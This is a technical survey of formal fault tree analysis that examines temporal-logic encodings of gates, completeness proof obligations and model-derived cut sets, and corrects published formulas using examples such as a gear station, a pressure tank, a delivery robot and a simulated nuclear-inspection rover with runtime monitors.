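The *Fault Tree Handbook* offers a priority-AND gate for such cases, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a specified order. Walker lists questions that the handbook leaves open, including whether events last and whether two events at the same moment count. Barragan Santiago and Faure choose one reading, in which a comes on first and stays on, and b then joins it. Their printed template is

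AG ¬(a ⇒ EF (a ∧ b))

They explain it as meaning that no state with a leads to another state where both a and b hold. That is a sensible requirement, but the formula means something else. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so ¬(a ⇒ EF (a ∧ b)) amounts to a ∧ ¬EF (a ∧ b). With AG in front, a has to hold in every reachable state, and a state with both must be unreachable. The template therefore reduces to

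AG (a ∧ ¬b)

In other words, the formula requires a to be always on and b always off. In the station, a is pd and b is M−, and the template is meant to prevent the controller from sending a loaded carriage back to the left. Instead, the formula requires that the sensor always detect a part and that the carriage never move left. The station is empty before the first wheel arrives, so it violates the formula from the start. The paper reports no model-checking run on the station's program, and one would probably have exposed the error immediately.

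The obvious repair is to replace the implication with "and":

AG ¬(a ∧ EF (a ∧ b))

This formula follows the verbal explanation closely but does not capture the order of a and b. EF includes the present moment, so any state in which both a and b hold already satisfies the part in brackets. The formula therefore forbids every such state and reduces to AG ¬(a ∧ b), the template for an ordinary AND gate. Requiring "another" state, as the verbal explanation does, hardly helps, because an overlap that lasts two cycles contains two such states.

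To preserve the order, the formula has to start from a moment when a is on without b, and then follow a without interruption:

AG ((a ∧ ¬b) ⇒ ¬E[a U (a ∧ b)])

Once a is on while b is off, no run may keep a on until b also turns on. The table applies the three formulas to systems that each have only one possible run, whose last state repeats forever.

| Run | What happens | Printed template | Obvious repair | Ordered version |
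|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither, a, both | a comes first and b joins it | violated | violated | violated |
| neither, b, both | b comes first and a joins it | violated | violated | satisfied |
| neither, both | a and b start together | violated | violated | satisfied |
| neither, a, neither, b | a is over before b starts | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| neither | nothing ever happens | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
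| a | a is on from the start, without b | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Only the first run contains the fault, and only the ordered formula distinguishes that run from the others. In any run that violates this formula, a is on alone just before b first joins it. The formula is therefore equivalent to a simpler rule that forbids any step from a state with only a on to a state with both on. A runtime monitor can check this rule by storing the previous state, but it will miss the order if both signals change between two readings.

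The third run depends on the system. In a similar standby system, Walker points out that the switch failing at the same moment as the main unit is just as fatal as the switch failing first. If a simultaneous start should count as a fault, the formula can be

AG (¬b ⇒ AX ¬(a ∧ b))

where AX means "in every possible next state". The system may then enter the overlap only from a state in which b was already on. A separate check has to confirm that it doesn't start with both.

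The fourth run depends on whether a lasts. For faults that come and go, Barragan Santiago and Faure suggest a ⇒ EF b in a footnote, but this has the same problem if it is put into the template. AG ((a ∧ ¬b) ⇒ ¬EF b) works, because it forbids b at any time after a has been true without b.

Neither version suits the carriage. It passes under the sensor, so pd presumably goes off again as soon as the carriage has moved on. The version for lasting events would then allow the controller to send a loaded carriage back from a point just beyond the sensor. The version for passing events would forbid the carriage from ever moving left again, including its normal return for the next wheel. The prohibition needs an end point:

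AG (pd ⇒ A[¬M− W trp])

After the sensor detects a part, the command to move left stays off until the carriage has reached the transfer position. Both signals in the fault are normal events, the kind Reif and colleagues did not want in a fault tree. Barragan Santiago and Faure deliberately include "part detected" because the command is wrong only in combination with it.

The same weak until appears in their template for an exclusive-OR gate with a condition on one input. Here the fault is that b occurs before a, and the property is

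A(¬b W a)

The template for this gate states that, on every run, b stays off until a comes on. Walker and Papadopoulos point out that the handbook describes the gate in two conflicting ways on the same page. According to the text, exactly one input must occur, so the output would switch off once the second input arrived. The drawing shows a gate that depends on the order of its inputs, and the template follows the drawing.

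For the robot, let T mean "the start-up self-test has passed". A(¬V W T) then requires the drive command to stay off until the test has passed. It places no restriction on the robot after that first pass, so it still holds if the pass expires overnight and the robot sets off the next morning without a new test. AG ¬(V ∧ ¬T) is false in that case. The two formulas agree whenever T stays true once it has become true.

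### Gates that measure time

To express delays, Barragan Santiago and Faure use two gates from Palshikar's temporal fault trees. FORPASTₙ x is true if x is true now and has been for the last n time units. WITHINₙ x is true if x is true now or was true at some point in the last n time units. WITHINₙ x is therefore false exactly when FORPASTₙ ¬x is true. Walker explains that the gates refer to the past because Palshikar designed them to find the cause of a failure from a log.

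In the gear station, they describe a fault of omission. The carriage has been waiting at the testing position for n time units and the controller hasn't commanded the cylinder to extend:

FORPASTₙ tp ∧ ¬WITHINₙ V+

Common model checkers for timed systems did not accept Palshikar's logic, so Barragan Santiago and Faure offer two translations. The one for model checkers without clocks drops the deadline:

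AG (tp ⇒ AF V+)

The formula requires that whenever the carriage is at the testing position, every run eventually reaches a state in which the controller commands the cylinder to extend. That command could come a week later, or for a different wheel. A program that tests only every second wheel therefore satisfies the formula as long as wheels keep arriving, because an extension for another wheel eventually follows each untested one. A correct program can also violate the formula, because after the last test of the day the carriage is briefly still in position with the extension command off, and the formula requires another extension that does not occur.

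Both problems disappear if the obligation starts on arrival and ends before departure. With r true only in the first control cycle after the carriage reaches the testing position, the property becomes

AG (r ⇒ A[tp U V+])

The carriage must then stay where it is until the controller commands the cylinder to extend. There is still no limit on how long this may take.

The second translation, which Barragan Santiago and Faure prefer, keeps the limit. It uses a timed automaton, a state machine with a clock, that runs alongside the model of the controller:

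1. The automaton waits in a state called Init until tp becomes true, then sets its clock to zero and moves to a state called Verif.
2. If V+ comes on while it is in Verif, it moves to Final.
3. If the clock reaches n first, it moves to Error.

The model checker then only has to establish that no run reaches Error. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, can do this.

The automaton can give a different result from the gate it replaces. Suppose n is two seconds and the carriage leaves after one second without a test. The gate doesn't register a fault, because the carriage didn't wait two seconds. The automaton doesn't check whether the carriage is still there, so it reaches Error, which is the better result for a testing station. However, the published description includes no transition from Final back to Init. Without one, the automaton checks the first wheel and ignores all later ones.

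Barragan Santiago and Faure leave open whether their gates can describe every controller fault and whether the method works on larger systems. They also regard finding minimal cut sets for trees with these gates as unsolved.

### A stopping deadline for the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, its detector raises the flag when a person is 0.8 metres ahead, and the robot needs 0.5 metres to brake. That leaves 0.3 metres, so if the person stands still, the program has 0.3 seconds to switch the drive off.

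Temporal logics with time limits can express this directly. F[0,0.3] φ means that φ holds at some moment between now and 0.3 seconds from now. The obvious formula is

G (O ⇒ F[0,0.3] ¬V)

Because the formula has a deadline, a monitor can report a breach as soon as the time runs out, which it could not do for the plain F ¬V. But the formula only requires a moment with the drive off. Suppose the flag goes up and stays up while the program repeatedly switches the drive command on for 290 milliseconds and off for 10. From any point in this run, the next moment with the drive off is at most 290 milliseconds away, so the formula holds. Yet the robot's drive is on about 97% of the time, and the robot runs into the person at nearly full speed.

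The drive has to go off and stay off while the flag is up:

G (O ⇒ F[0,0.3] (¬V W ¬O))

Within 0.3 seconds, the drive must be off and stay off until the flag clears. The flickering drive now violates the property because the command comes back on while the flag is still up. A robot that stops after 0.2 seconds and waits satisfies it, even if the robot is facing a wall and the flag never clears.

The deadline is meant for a robot that is already moving, but it also allows a parked robot to set off towards a person and drive for up to 0.3 seconds. The ordered version of the priority-AND template prevents this, with O as a and V as b:

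G ((O ∧ ¬V) ⇒ ¬(O U (O ∧ V)))

The single combination O ∧ V from the fault tree produces two properties, one for each order of events. If the flag goes up while the drive is off, the program must not start the drive until the flag has cleared. If the drive is already on when the flag goes up, the program must stop it within 0.3 seconds.

The robot can still satisfy the deadline formula without ever stopping if the detector loses the person intermittently. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second and loses the person in every third one, so that the flag is up for 0.2 seconds, down for 0.1, and then up again. Whenever the flag is up, it goes down within 0.3 seconds, and at that moment ¬V W ¬O is true whatever the drive is doing. The rule against starting doesn't apply because the drive was never off.

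The WITHIN gate closes this gap. Let D be WITHIN₁ O, with time in seconds, so that D is true if the flag is up now or was up at some point in the last second. Replacing O with D in both formulas gives

G (D ⇒ F[0,0.3] (¬V W ¬D))  
G ((D ∧ ¬V) ⇒ ¬(D U (D ∧ V)))

A flag that drops out for a tenth of a second no longer interrupts D, so the robot has to stop within 0.3 seconds of the first detection and wait until the flag has been down for a full second. This adds a second of waiting at every obstacle, including cardboard boxes. One second is an example, and the right figure depends on how long the detector can fail to detect a person who is still there. If it fails for longer than the chosen time, the robot may drive on without violating either formula, and the case belongs to the tree's other branch, M.

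## Checking that the fault tree itself is right

Every property derived for the delivery robot so far depends on a fault tree that nobody has checked. The porter's trolley example showed the danger with an invented accident. *Formale Fehlerbaumanalyse* (Thums, 2004) describes real accidents involving the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that injured or killed patients in six accidents between 1985 and 1987. Analysts had drawn a fault tree for the machine but left out the software, because extensive testing seemed to rule out software errors. The fatal errors were in the software, and a year and a half passed before anyone examined it closely as a possible cause.

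The main remedy is to build a formal model of the system, including the ways its parts can fail, and to test each gate of the tree against that model. Each gate becomes a proof obligation, a formula that has to hold on every run of the model. Torrini and colleagues relied on railway experts to vouch for the completeness of their gates, but a machine can check this when there is a formal model.

### Gates as proof obligations

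*Formal fault tree semantics* (Schellhorn, Thums and Reif, 2002) states these obligations in interval temporal logic, which, like the duration calculus, describes stretches of a run. This is needed because a cause often comes before its effect. In the level crossing that Reif and colleagues studied, the barriers may be open while a train has permission to cross because they started to open after the train received permission. They start to open before the dangerous state occurs, so an implication about a single moment would be false even though the tree is right.

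They therefore use two families of gates. A decomposition gate restates its output in more specific terms, and its inputs hold at the same time as the output. A cause-effect gate allows its inputs to come earlier. The formulas need four operators, given here as words instead of the boxes and diamonds in the thesis:

- EVERY φ: φ holds on every stretch of the run.
- SOME φ: φ holds on at least one stretch of the run.
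- START φ: φ holds on a stretch that begins where the run begins.
- φ ; ψ ("chop"): one can cut the run in two so that φ holds on the first part and ψ on the second.

For a gate with inputs X and Y and output Z, the completeness conditions are:

| Gate | Completeness condition |
|---|---|
| Decomposition AND | EVERY (Z ⇒ X ∧ Y) |
| Decomposition OR | EVERY (Z ⇒ X ∨ Y) |
| Cause-effect OR | ¬(¬SOME (X ∨ Y) ; START Z) |
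| Cause-effect AND, inputs together | ¬(¬SOME (X ∧ Y) ; START Z) |
| Cause-effect AND, inputs at any time | ¬(¬SOME X ; START Z) ∧ ¬(¬SOME Y ; START Z) |

The condition for the cause-effect OR gate requires that X or Y has occurred by the time Z begins. The parts of the run before and after that point share the state where they meet, so a momentary cause may coincide with the start of its effect. A cause that lasts for some time must have ended by then. An earlier formula by Hansen and colleagues was more lenient. Reif and colleagues give the example of an overpressure that lasts 50 seconds and a valve that breaks 30 seconds into it. The earlier formula accepts the broken valve as the cause of the overpressure, because the valve broke before the overpressure ended.

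Two more gates, one in each family, attach a side condition that is not a fault. They mark where the analyst deliberately dropped a condition to gain a safety margin. In the crossing's tree, for example, open barriers plus permission count as a fault even if the train is still far away. Similarly, the robot's derived property does not depend on whether anyone is in the robot's path.

The minimal cut set theorem, an early form of which Reif and colleagues proved, connects these local checks to the accident:

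*If every gate's completeness condition holds on a run, and every minimal cut set contains an event that never occurs during that run, then the top event never occurs during it either.*

To see why, suppose that the top event occurs. Its gate is complete, so all of its inputs must have occurred if it is an AND gate, and at least one if it is an OR gate. The same is true of each input that occurred, down to the leaves. The basic events reached this way include a whole minimal cut set, which contradicts the assumption. Thums proved the theorem by induction over the structure of the tree, using the interactive theorem prover KIV.

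The theorem's condition is stronger than the safety conditions derived earlier. G ¬(P ∧ B) only requires that nobody is in the robot's path while its brakes are broken, whereas the theorem requires that one of these two events never happens. In a tree with only decomposition gates, the weaker condition is enough, because completeness then means that the ordinary Boolean implication holds at every moment. The weaker condition may not be enough below a cause-effect gate, because a brake failure that was repaired last year still counts as an earlier cause, so preventing the two events from coinciding no longer guarantees safety.

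The correctness of every gate does not guarantee the correctness of the whole tree. Even if each gate's inputs always lead to its output, all the events in a minimal cut set may occur without an accident, because two intermediate events that must coincide may happen at different times. Thums therefore defines the meaning of a tree by completeness alone and uses correctness checks to find listed causes that are harmless.

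### A pressure tank with a missing cause

Thums and Schellhorn (2003), in *Model Checking FTA*, translated the completeness conditions into CTL so that ordinary model checkers could test them automatically. The condition for a cause-effect OR gate becomes

¬E[¬(X ∨ Y) U (Z ∧ ¬(X ∨ Y))]

No run may reach Z before X or Y has occurred. This is equivalent to A(¬Z W (X ∨ Y)), which has the same form as the weak-until template of Barragan Santiago and Faure.

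The translation works only for momentary events. A CTL formula for "the pump runs for 61 seconds" has to specify whether this happens on all futures or on some. Requiring it on all futures is too strict, because only the run that leads to the accident matters, and requiring it on some is too lenient, because the long pumping might belong to a different run. A small automaton running alongside the model solves this. It enters a state called "ok" once the pump has been running for 61 seconds, and entering that state is a momentary event, which CTL can handle.

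The case study is the pressure tank from the *Fault Tree Handbook*. A pump fills the tank until a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to a relay, K2, which stops the pump. A timer acts as a backup. In the thesis version, the tank is full after 54 seconds and bursts 6 seconds later, and the timer is set to 59 seconds. The model has eight modules, including one for the operator's button. Switches and relays can stick, which Thums models by adding a faulty transition next to the correct one, because replacing the correct one would produce a part that always fails.

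Formalising the fault tree revealed one error in the handbook, which presents the gate below "the tank bursts" as a restatement. It is a cause-effect gate, because its input, more than 60 seconds of pumping, takes time and has to come before the burst. With this change, the model checker RAVEN confirmed that all the gates were complete, which is unsurprising for a textbook example that people had studied for twenty years.

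Thums then removed a cause on purpose. Under one gate, K2 stays closed either because current still reaches it or because it fails to open. Without the second cause, the check failed, and RAVEN printed a run in which K2 was closed although the pressure switch was open and no current reached the relay. An analyst can use this run to identify the missing cause, add it to the tree, and repeat the check until no counterexample is left.

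However, a passed check can mean less than it seems to. In the simpler of the two versions that Thums verified, let p stand for "K2 has current" and c for "K2 can be closed at the next step". With both causes in place, the condition for this gate is

AG (c ⇒ p ∨ (¬p ∧ c))

In any model, the two causes cover every case in which K2 is closed, because K2 either has current or does not, and the tree defines the failure as being closed without current. The check on the top gate is more informative, because its result depends on how long the model tank takes to burst.

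Completeness is also relative to the model. Checking the delivery robot's fault tree would reveal the porter's trolley as a missing cause only if the model of the corridor included trolleys, or at least unexplained pushes. Otherwise, every gate would pass the check even though the tree omitted that cause.

Model checking also requires a finite model. In the level crossing example, the train has to multiply and divide unbounded numbers to calculate its braking distance, so Thums proved the tree complete in KIV instead.

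### Which faults are enough for an accident

Deductive cause-consequence analysis does not use the fault tree's gates. It uses a model of the system that includes faults. A set of faults is critical if the hazard can occur in the model when no fault outside the set occurs, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical. The minimal critical sets correspond to minimal cut sets, but they come from the model rather than an analyst's diagram.

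Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues (2016), in *Fault-aware modeling and specification for efficient formal safety analysis*, give the original definition in CTL. For a set of faults Γ, let only(Γ) mean that no fault outside Γ is occurring. Γ is critical for a hazard H if

E[only(Γ) U (only(Γ) ∧ H)]

Some run must reach the hazard without any fault outside Γ. The second only(Γ) rules out such a fault at the last step, when the hazard occurs.

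For the delivery robot, the component faults are B and M, which gives four sets to check. The first is the empty set, which is critical if the robot can strike a person when nothing has failed. This can happen if the control program leaves the drive on after the flag goes up, which is the combination {P, O, V} from the fault tree. Every larger set is then critical too, since the definition permits the faults in Γ without requiring them. Once the program is correct, {B} and {M} are the minimal critical sets, and {B, M} needs no separate check. Skipping sets this way matters because eleven faults would give 2,048 sets.

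The result comes with a guarantee similar to the minimal cut set theorem. If at least one fault in each minimal critical set never occurs, the hazard never occurs in the model.

One drawback of the CTL definition is practical. A model checker explains why a formula fails, and this formula fails when Γ is harmless. An engineer wants the opposite, an explanation of how a dangerous set leads to the accident. Habermaier and colleagues therefore reverse the question and call Γ safe if every run satisfies the LTL formula

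¬(only(Γ) U (only(Γ) ∧ H))

If Γ is critical, this formula fails, and the counterexample is a run that leads to the hazard. Negating the CTL formula would also reverse the question, but LTL lets engineers include assumptions about how faults persist, for example that a broken part stays broken.

The large gains in speed come from two other changes. Older models record at every step whether each fault is present, even when it makes no difference. A timer that cannot signal, for instance, is harmless until the moment it should. Habermaier and colleagues count a fault only when it affects what the system does, which leaves far fewer states. They also delete all faults outside Γ from the model before each check, so that the formula shrinks to G ¬H. They measured both changes on three systems:

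| System | Faults | Exploring all states: older models | Exploring all states: new models | Full analysis: faults kept | Full analysis: faults deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height control for the Elbe Tunnel in Hamburg | 11 | 1.5 days | 14.2 s | 3,010 s | 33.1 s |
| Radio-controlled level crossing | 7 | 12 min | 1.9 s | 23 s | 1.4 s |
| Haemodialysis machine | 8 | 3 min | 10.1 s | 1,040 s | 15.9 s |

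The new models made exploration between 18 and 9,127 times faster than in earlier versions of the group's own tool, S#, which visits states one at a time. Deleting faults made the full analysis another 16 to 91 times faster. NuSMV, a model checker that handles whole sets of states at once, explored a hand-written model of the tunnel almost instantly, even with the older way of modelling faults. On the level crossing, S# was faster than NuSMV.

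Their paper also analyses a pressure tank, and its result depends heavily on the model. The only minimal critical set contains two events, the sensor not reporting a full tank and the timer not signalling. In the handbook's tank, as Selvaraj and colleagues confirmed, a single stuck relay is enough. The newer model replaces the relays with a software controller, so that single fault cannot occur. Each analysis is correct for the tank it models, but an engineer could not use either one to discover that they had modelled the wrong tank.

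### Computing the tree from a model

If a model can reveal the critical sets, a tool can also draw the tree. FSAP/NuSMV-SA, which Bozzano and Villafiorita, in *The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform*, describe, came out of a European project with the aircraft industry. It works in five steps:

1. The engineer chooses failure modes from a library, such as "stuck at a value" or "inverted", and the tool adds them to a model of the normal system.
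2. The tool computes all the states that the extended model can reach.
3. It keeps those in which the top event holds.
4. It discards every variable except the ones that record failures.
5. It reduces the remaining Boolean formula to its minimal cut sets.

The paper's example is a circuit that adds two bits and keeps only the last digit, so 1 + 1 gives 0. The top event is an output of 1 when both inputs are 0. The tool finds three explanations: the adder is stuck at 1, only the first bit is inverted, or only the second bit is inverted. If both bits are inverted, the errors cancel out. An AND/OR tree cannot express this, because further failures never make its top event false. The tool can therefore include "this part has not failed" among the events in a cut set.

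A computed tree also loses the order of events, because the fourth step discards everything about how the run unfolded. Bozzano and Villafiorita compensate by attaching an example run to each cut set and using a separate analysis to determine whether the failures must occur in a particular order. Their version assumed that failed parts stay failed.

Model size was a more serious problem. With the manufacturer Alenia, the researchers built six models of an aircraft's secondary power system, which drives its hydraulic and electrical equipment. The tool generated fault trees for four of them. It ran out of memory on one of the two detailed models that covered both sides of the aircraft and exceeded the 72-hour limit on the other. The memory limit was only 1 gigabyte, so a modern machine would get further, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Alenia's safety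 engineers found the trees from the simpler models informative enough.

The computed trees are also flat. They list the cut sets under a single OR gate, with no intermediate events to show how the failures lead to the accident. For one requirement on the Airbus A320's hydraulic system, the list had more than 200 entries. Habermaier and colleagues name COMPASS as one of the later tools that perform similar analyses.

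Lindsay, Winter and Yatapanage, in *Safety assessment using Behavior Trees and Model Checking*, extract cut sets one at a time from the same Airbus system. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and losing all of them should take at least three independent failures. The analyst uses a model checker to test whether the aircraft can lose all three, and a counterexample shows a combination of failures that causes the loss. The analyst then adds the assumption that those failures do not all occur and runs the check again. When the checker finds no more counterexamples, the list of cut sets is complete for the model. The model covers only taxiing, take-off and climb, and it excludes pilot error, so the list has the same limits.

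### Why draw the tree by hand?

To check a hand-drawn fault tree, an engineer needs a formal model that includes the faults, their effects and the surroundings. But with such a model, the engineer can use a model checker to test directly whether AG ¬H holds, or have a tool compute the cut sets. The model needed to check the tree therefore seems to make the tree redundant.

One reply is that a full model is impractical for many projects. The Paris railway project avoided one for this reason, and Alenia's most detailed models were too large for FSAP. A fault tree helps in these cases because it reduces the question to a few properties of the software, which engineers can check without modelling everything else. However, experts still have to judge whether the tree is complete, so this reply justifies using the tree but not the proof obligations.

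An engineer can check a completeness condition without modelling the whole system, because each condition mentions only a few parts. To check why K2 stays closed, the engineer needs a model of the relay and its current, and can let everything else behave arbitrarily. If the condition holds in this model, it also holds in the real system, provided the model of the relay is accurate. The check may raise false alarms, because the arbitrary behaviour includes things that never happen. It also becomes harder towards the top of the tree, where the events involve more of the system and its surroundings.

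Reif and colleagues offer a different defence: drawing a tree can expose mistakes in the model. In their example, a railway crossing closed its barriers for a limited time and then reopened them. A train that had received permission to cross kept treating the crossing as safe, so a slow train could arrive after the barriers had reopened. They found this flaw through the fault tree and proposed that the controller should report to the control centre and wait for instructions instead of opening the barriers. The example isn't conclusive, because the time limit was already in the model and a model checker could have found the same run.

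Reif and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that a fault tree can reveal what a formal model omits. A control program may record that it has started a motor, and a modeller may use that record as the state of the motor. The motor always starts in such a model, so model checking can't find an accident in which it fails to start. An analyst who works backwards from the accident is likely to ask what happens if the motor fails to start, and the modeller then has to represent the motor's state separately from the program's record. Reif and colleagues therefore begin with an informal model and an informal tree, use the tree to decide what the formal model must contain, and only then formalise and verify the tree. The tree still depends on what the analyst thinks of, but its omissions need not be the same as the modeller's.

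### Questions about the tree alone

Some research that also carries the name "model checking" never compares the tree with a system. BFL, the Boolean logic of Nicoletti and colleagues, is a language for asking questions about a fault tree. Its formulas refer to the tree's events, and an algorithm evaluates them for one combination of basic events or for all combinations. For the delivery robot, an engineer could ask:

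- ∀(B ⇒ H): do failed brakes always lead to a collision? The answer is no, and the counterexample is a robot with failed brakes and nobody in its path.
- MCS(H)[V ↦ 0]: which sets are minimal if the drive command is off? These are {P, B} and {P, M}.
- ∀(¬S ⇒ ¬H): does stopping always prevent a collision? The answer is yes.

The last answer follows from the gate H = P ∧ S, so it would be the same even if porters pushed robots into people every day. BFL can also test whether two events are independent or whether an event has no effect on the accident. These questions help an analyst notice that a tree doesn't match what was intended, but only comparing the tree with the system can show that it is wrong. The same applies to PFL, a later logic that adds probabilities.

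Caltais and colleagues use the tree to explain a past accident. They apply Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, in which an event is a cause, roughly, if the outcome would have been different without it. The theory has three versions, called original, updated and modified. Under the first two, if all the events in a minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is a cause of the accident. If no event in the tree feeds into more than one gate, as in the robot's tree, no other basic event is a cause.

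Suppose the robot hits a person after its brakes have failed and its detector has missed the person. {P, B} and {P, M} have both occurred, so the original and updated versions count P, B and M each as a cause. Under the modified version, B and M together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself, because the robot would still have hit the person if only one of them had occurred.

Two fault trees that give the same result for every combination of basic events can imply different causes, because the theory treats each intermediate event as a real event that one could change separately. Caltais and colleagues regard this as an advantage. It also means that an investigator has to justify the tree's structure, not just its cut sets.

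Errors in the tree carry over to the explanation of an accident. Suppose the brakes work, but the detector misses a person and the robot drives into them. The drive command V is on, but the flag O is down, so {P, O, V} has not occurred and the tree gives only P and M as causes. The robot would have done no harm if it had been standing still, but that branch of the tree omits movement as a condition. If an analyst adds the drive command as a condition on the branch, V also becomes a cause of the accident.

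## Fault trees applied to robots and vehicles

The railways, tanks and gear stations in the earlier examples follow fixed routines, but robots and automated vehicles choose their own routes and actions. Several research groups have tried fault trees on them. The most direct attempt is *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022), which derives runtime monitors from a tree for a simulated rover that inspects a simulated nuclear facility.

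### A rover in a nuclear facility

The rover is a model of the Jackal, a four-wheeled ground vehicle, with a radiation sensor added. It starts at the entrance and visits a series of waypoints. At each one it measures radiation and uses a camera to look for leaking barrels and pipes. If a reading reaches 250 units, an arbitrary figure chosen for the demonstration, the rover must immediately stop what it is doing and return to the entrance for decontamination.

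The rover's software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs (nodes) exchange messages over named channels (topics). A monitor can read these messages regardless of how the nodes work, so the method needs no model of the rover's decision-making.

The tree is an attack-fault tree, which includes deliberate attacks among the causes as well as faults. Its top event is that radiation damages the rover. The method has six steps:

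1. Draw an attack-fault tree for the system.
2. Develop the system until a prototype or simulation can run.
3. Prune the branches that do not need a monitor.
4. Match every remaining node except the root to an event that a monitor can observe.
5. Follow the branches of the tree to extract the properties.
6. Generate the monitors.

The first two steps are ordinary engineering work. Cardoso and colleagues describe steps 3 and 4 as manual, and in step 4 the engineers rely on execution logs or the developers' knowledge. Step 5 is partly automatic. Each type of gate has a fixed translation, but a person has to assemble the translations because there is no formal language for the tree that a program could read. Only step 6 is fully automatic.

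### Translating the gates into event patterns

The properties are written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes sets of event sequences. Placing two terms side by side means that one follows the other, ∨ separates alternatives, and a vertical bar allows any order. For three events, the translations are:

- OR: a ∨ b ∨ c
- AND, in any order: a | b | c
- Sequential AND, from left to right: a b c
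- Voting gate, at least two of three: (a (b ∨ c)) ∨ (b (a ∨ c)) ∨ (c (a ∨ b))

Attack-fault trees have three more gates, including the priority-AND, but the rover's tree did not need them. None of the gates can express a deadline.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that the AND gate would be awkward in LTL because the formula would have to list every possible order: (a ∧ b ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ c ∧ b) and so on, six versions for three events. This is a mistake. In LTL, ∧ does not express an order, so all six versions are the same formula, and that formula requires the three events to happen at the same moment. To require all three in any order, one can write

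F a ∧ F b ∧ F c

This formula has one part per event, so it has ten parts for ten events, whereas a list of every possible order would have 3,628,800 entries. Such a list is necessary only in a language that can do little more than put events in sequence.

RML still makes sense because the rover's properties compare values from different messages, such as the time of a radiation reading and the time of a later command. RML can store a value and reuse it later in the pattern, which plain LTL cannot do.

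### Pruning the tree

Below the root of the full tree, an OR gate separates a rover on its way to a waypoint from one that has arrived. In both cases the rover then takes a radiation reading and collects images, and an AND gate joins the two activities. The image branch ends in a voting gate that triggers when at least two of three faults occur: a blurred image, an unrecognised image or point-cloud data in the wrong format.

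The radiation branch describes a sequence in which a new radiation message arrives, its value is high, and the rover receives a command to move somewhere other than the entrance. The branch ends in an OR gate with three inputs: the battery is flat, the rover fails to leave the area in under ten seconds, or an attacker alters the waypoint on its way from the control program to the route planner.

Cardoso and colleagues removed the image branch on the assumption that other techniques had already verified it, and the flat battery because the simulation had no battery model. The image branch was an input to an AND gate, so removing it is safe. As with deleting an unobservable condition, the monitor may raise more alarms, but it will not miss any. The flat battery, however, was an input to an OR gate and therefore a separate route to the accident. Without it, no property covers a rover that is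 stranded beside a leak with a flat battery.

The tree also orders events in time from top to bottom, whereas in most fault trees the causes at the bottom come before the events above them. The rover setting off appears near the top, and the rover staying too long appears at the bottom. The tree describes the sequence of events in a failed mission more than it breaks down the causes, and each property follows that sequence from top to bottom.

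### Four properties and their merger

Two OR gates with two inputs each remain after pruning, which gives four branches and four properties. All four contain the same middle part. The rover receives a command to inspect the waypoint, the sensor reports at least 250 units at time T1, and at time T2 the rover receives a command to move to a new waypoint N that is not the entrance. They differ in how they begin and end:

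| Property | Begins with | Ends with | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | a command to move to the inspection waypoint | T2 ≥ T1 + 10 seconds | fault |
| φ2 | arrival at the inspection waypoint | T2 ≥ T1 + 10 seconds | fault |
| φ3 | a command to move to the inspection waypoint | the planner receives a goal other than N | attack |
| φ4 | arrival at the inspection waypoint | the planner receives a goal other than N | attack |

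Since φ1 and φ2 differ only in their first event, an OR at the start merges them. The same works for φ3 and φ4. A second OR at the end combines the two results into a single property, φ. Cardoso and colleagues found it easier to write the four properties separately and merge them than to write φ directly. The engineer can generate one monitor for the whole tree, one per branch, or one for faults and another for attacks. Separate monitors are useful if faults and attacks call for different responses.

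### Testing the rover's monitor

The rover's properties describe bad behaviour, whereas the safety conditions derived earlier, such as G ¬(O ∧ V), describe good behaviour. The verdicts therefore have the opposite meaning. "Satisfied" means that the monitor has detected a fault or an attack, and "violated" means that the run no longer fits the bad pattern. The verdict is "undecided" until one of these is certain.

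In one of the published runs, the monitor detects a fault:

| Time in seconds | Event | Verdict on φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | command to move to waypoint 0 | undecided |
| 15.6 | command to inspect waypoint 0 | undecided |
| 16.1 | radiation reading of 257 | undecided |
| 30.241 | command to move to waypoint 1 | satisfied |

The last command comes 14.1 seconds after the high reading, which exceeds the ten-second limit. In the corresponding good run, it comes after 1.4 seconds and the verdict is "violated".

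The monitor checks the time limit only when another move command arrives. In the bad run, the ten-second limit expired at 26.1 seconds, but the alarm came four seconds later, when the rover had just been told to leave. If no further command arrives, the verdict stays undecided however long the rover stands in the radiation. This would happen if the control program crashed, which is when an alarm matters most.

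A monitor with its own clock would solve this problem. With h for "a high reading arrives" and m for "the rover has left the area", the property becomes

G (h ⇒ F[0,10] m)

The event m should come from the rover's position, not from a command, because a rover with a jammed wheel can still receive commands.

Another problem is that φ1 and φ2 require both a late command and a wrong destination. According to the mission's own rule, either one is a fault by itself. If "immediately" means within ten seconds, the possible cases are:

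| Next move command after a high reading | Result for φ1 and φ2 | Mission rule |
|---|---|---|
| to the entrance in under 10 seconds | no fault | obeyed |
| to another waypoint in under 10 seconds | no fault | broken |
| to the entrance after 10 seconds or more | no fault | broken |
| to another waypoint after 10 seconds or more | fault | broken |
| none | undecided | broken |

The second row shows the published "good" run, in which the rover leaves promptly but drives on to waypoint 1 when it should be returning for decontamination. The tree needs an OR gate here, which would produce two properties, one for the deadline and one for the destination.

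The attack properties have a similar gap. The attack Cardoso and colleagues describe replaces the decontamination waypoint sent to the planner with a different one. φ3 and φ4 miss this attack because they apply only if the control program chose a destination other than the entrance. The monitor's code also differs from the formulas because its attack branch omits the second move command. In the published runs, the monitor treats a planner goal of 2 as an attack and a goal of 1 as no attack, but neither run contains the command that would show which waypoint the control program had chosen.

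Even a correct comparison would show only that the goal had changed. Discussing an earlier monitoring system for drones, Cardoso and colleagues themselves point out that faulty hardware or software can produce the same events as an attack.

These errors come from the tree and the manual steps, not from RML or the program that generates the monitors. The evaluation used eight short runs, one good and one bad for each branch, and all eight gave the expected verdicts. These results show that the tools can turn a formula into a working monitor, but they are much weaker evidence that the formula describes the hazard. A run with a motionless rover would have exposed the main problem. The tree does help users interpret an alarm, because they can look up its branch without searching through the log.

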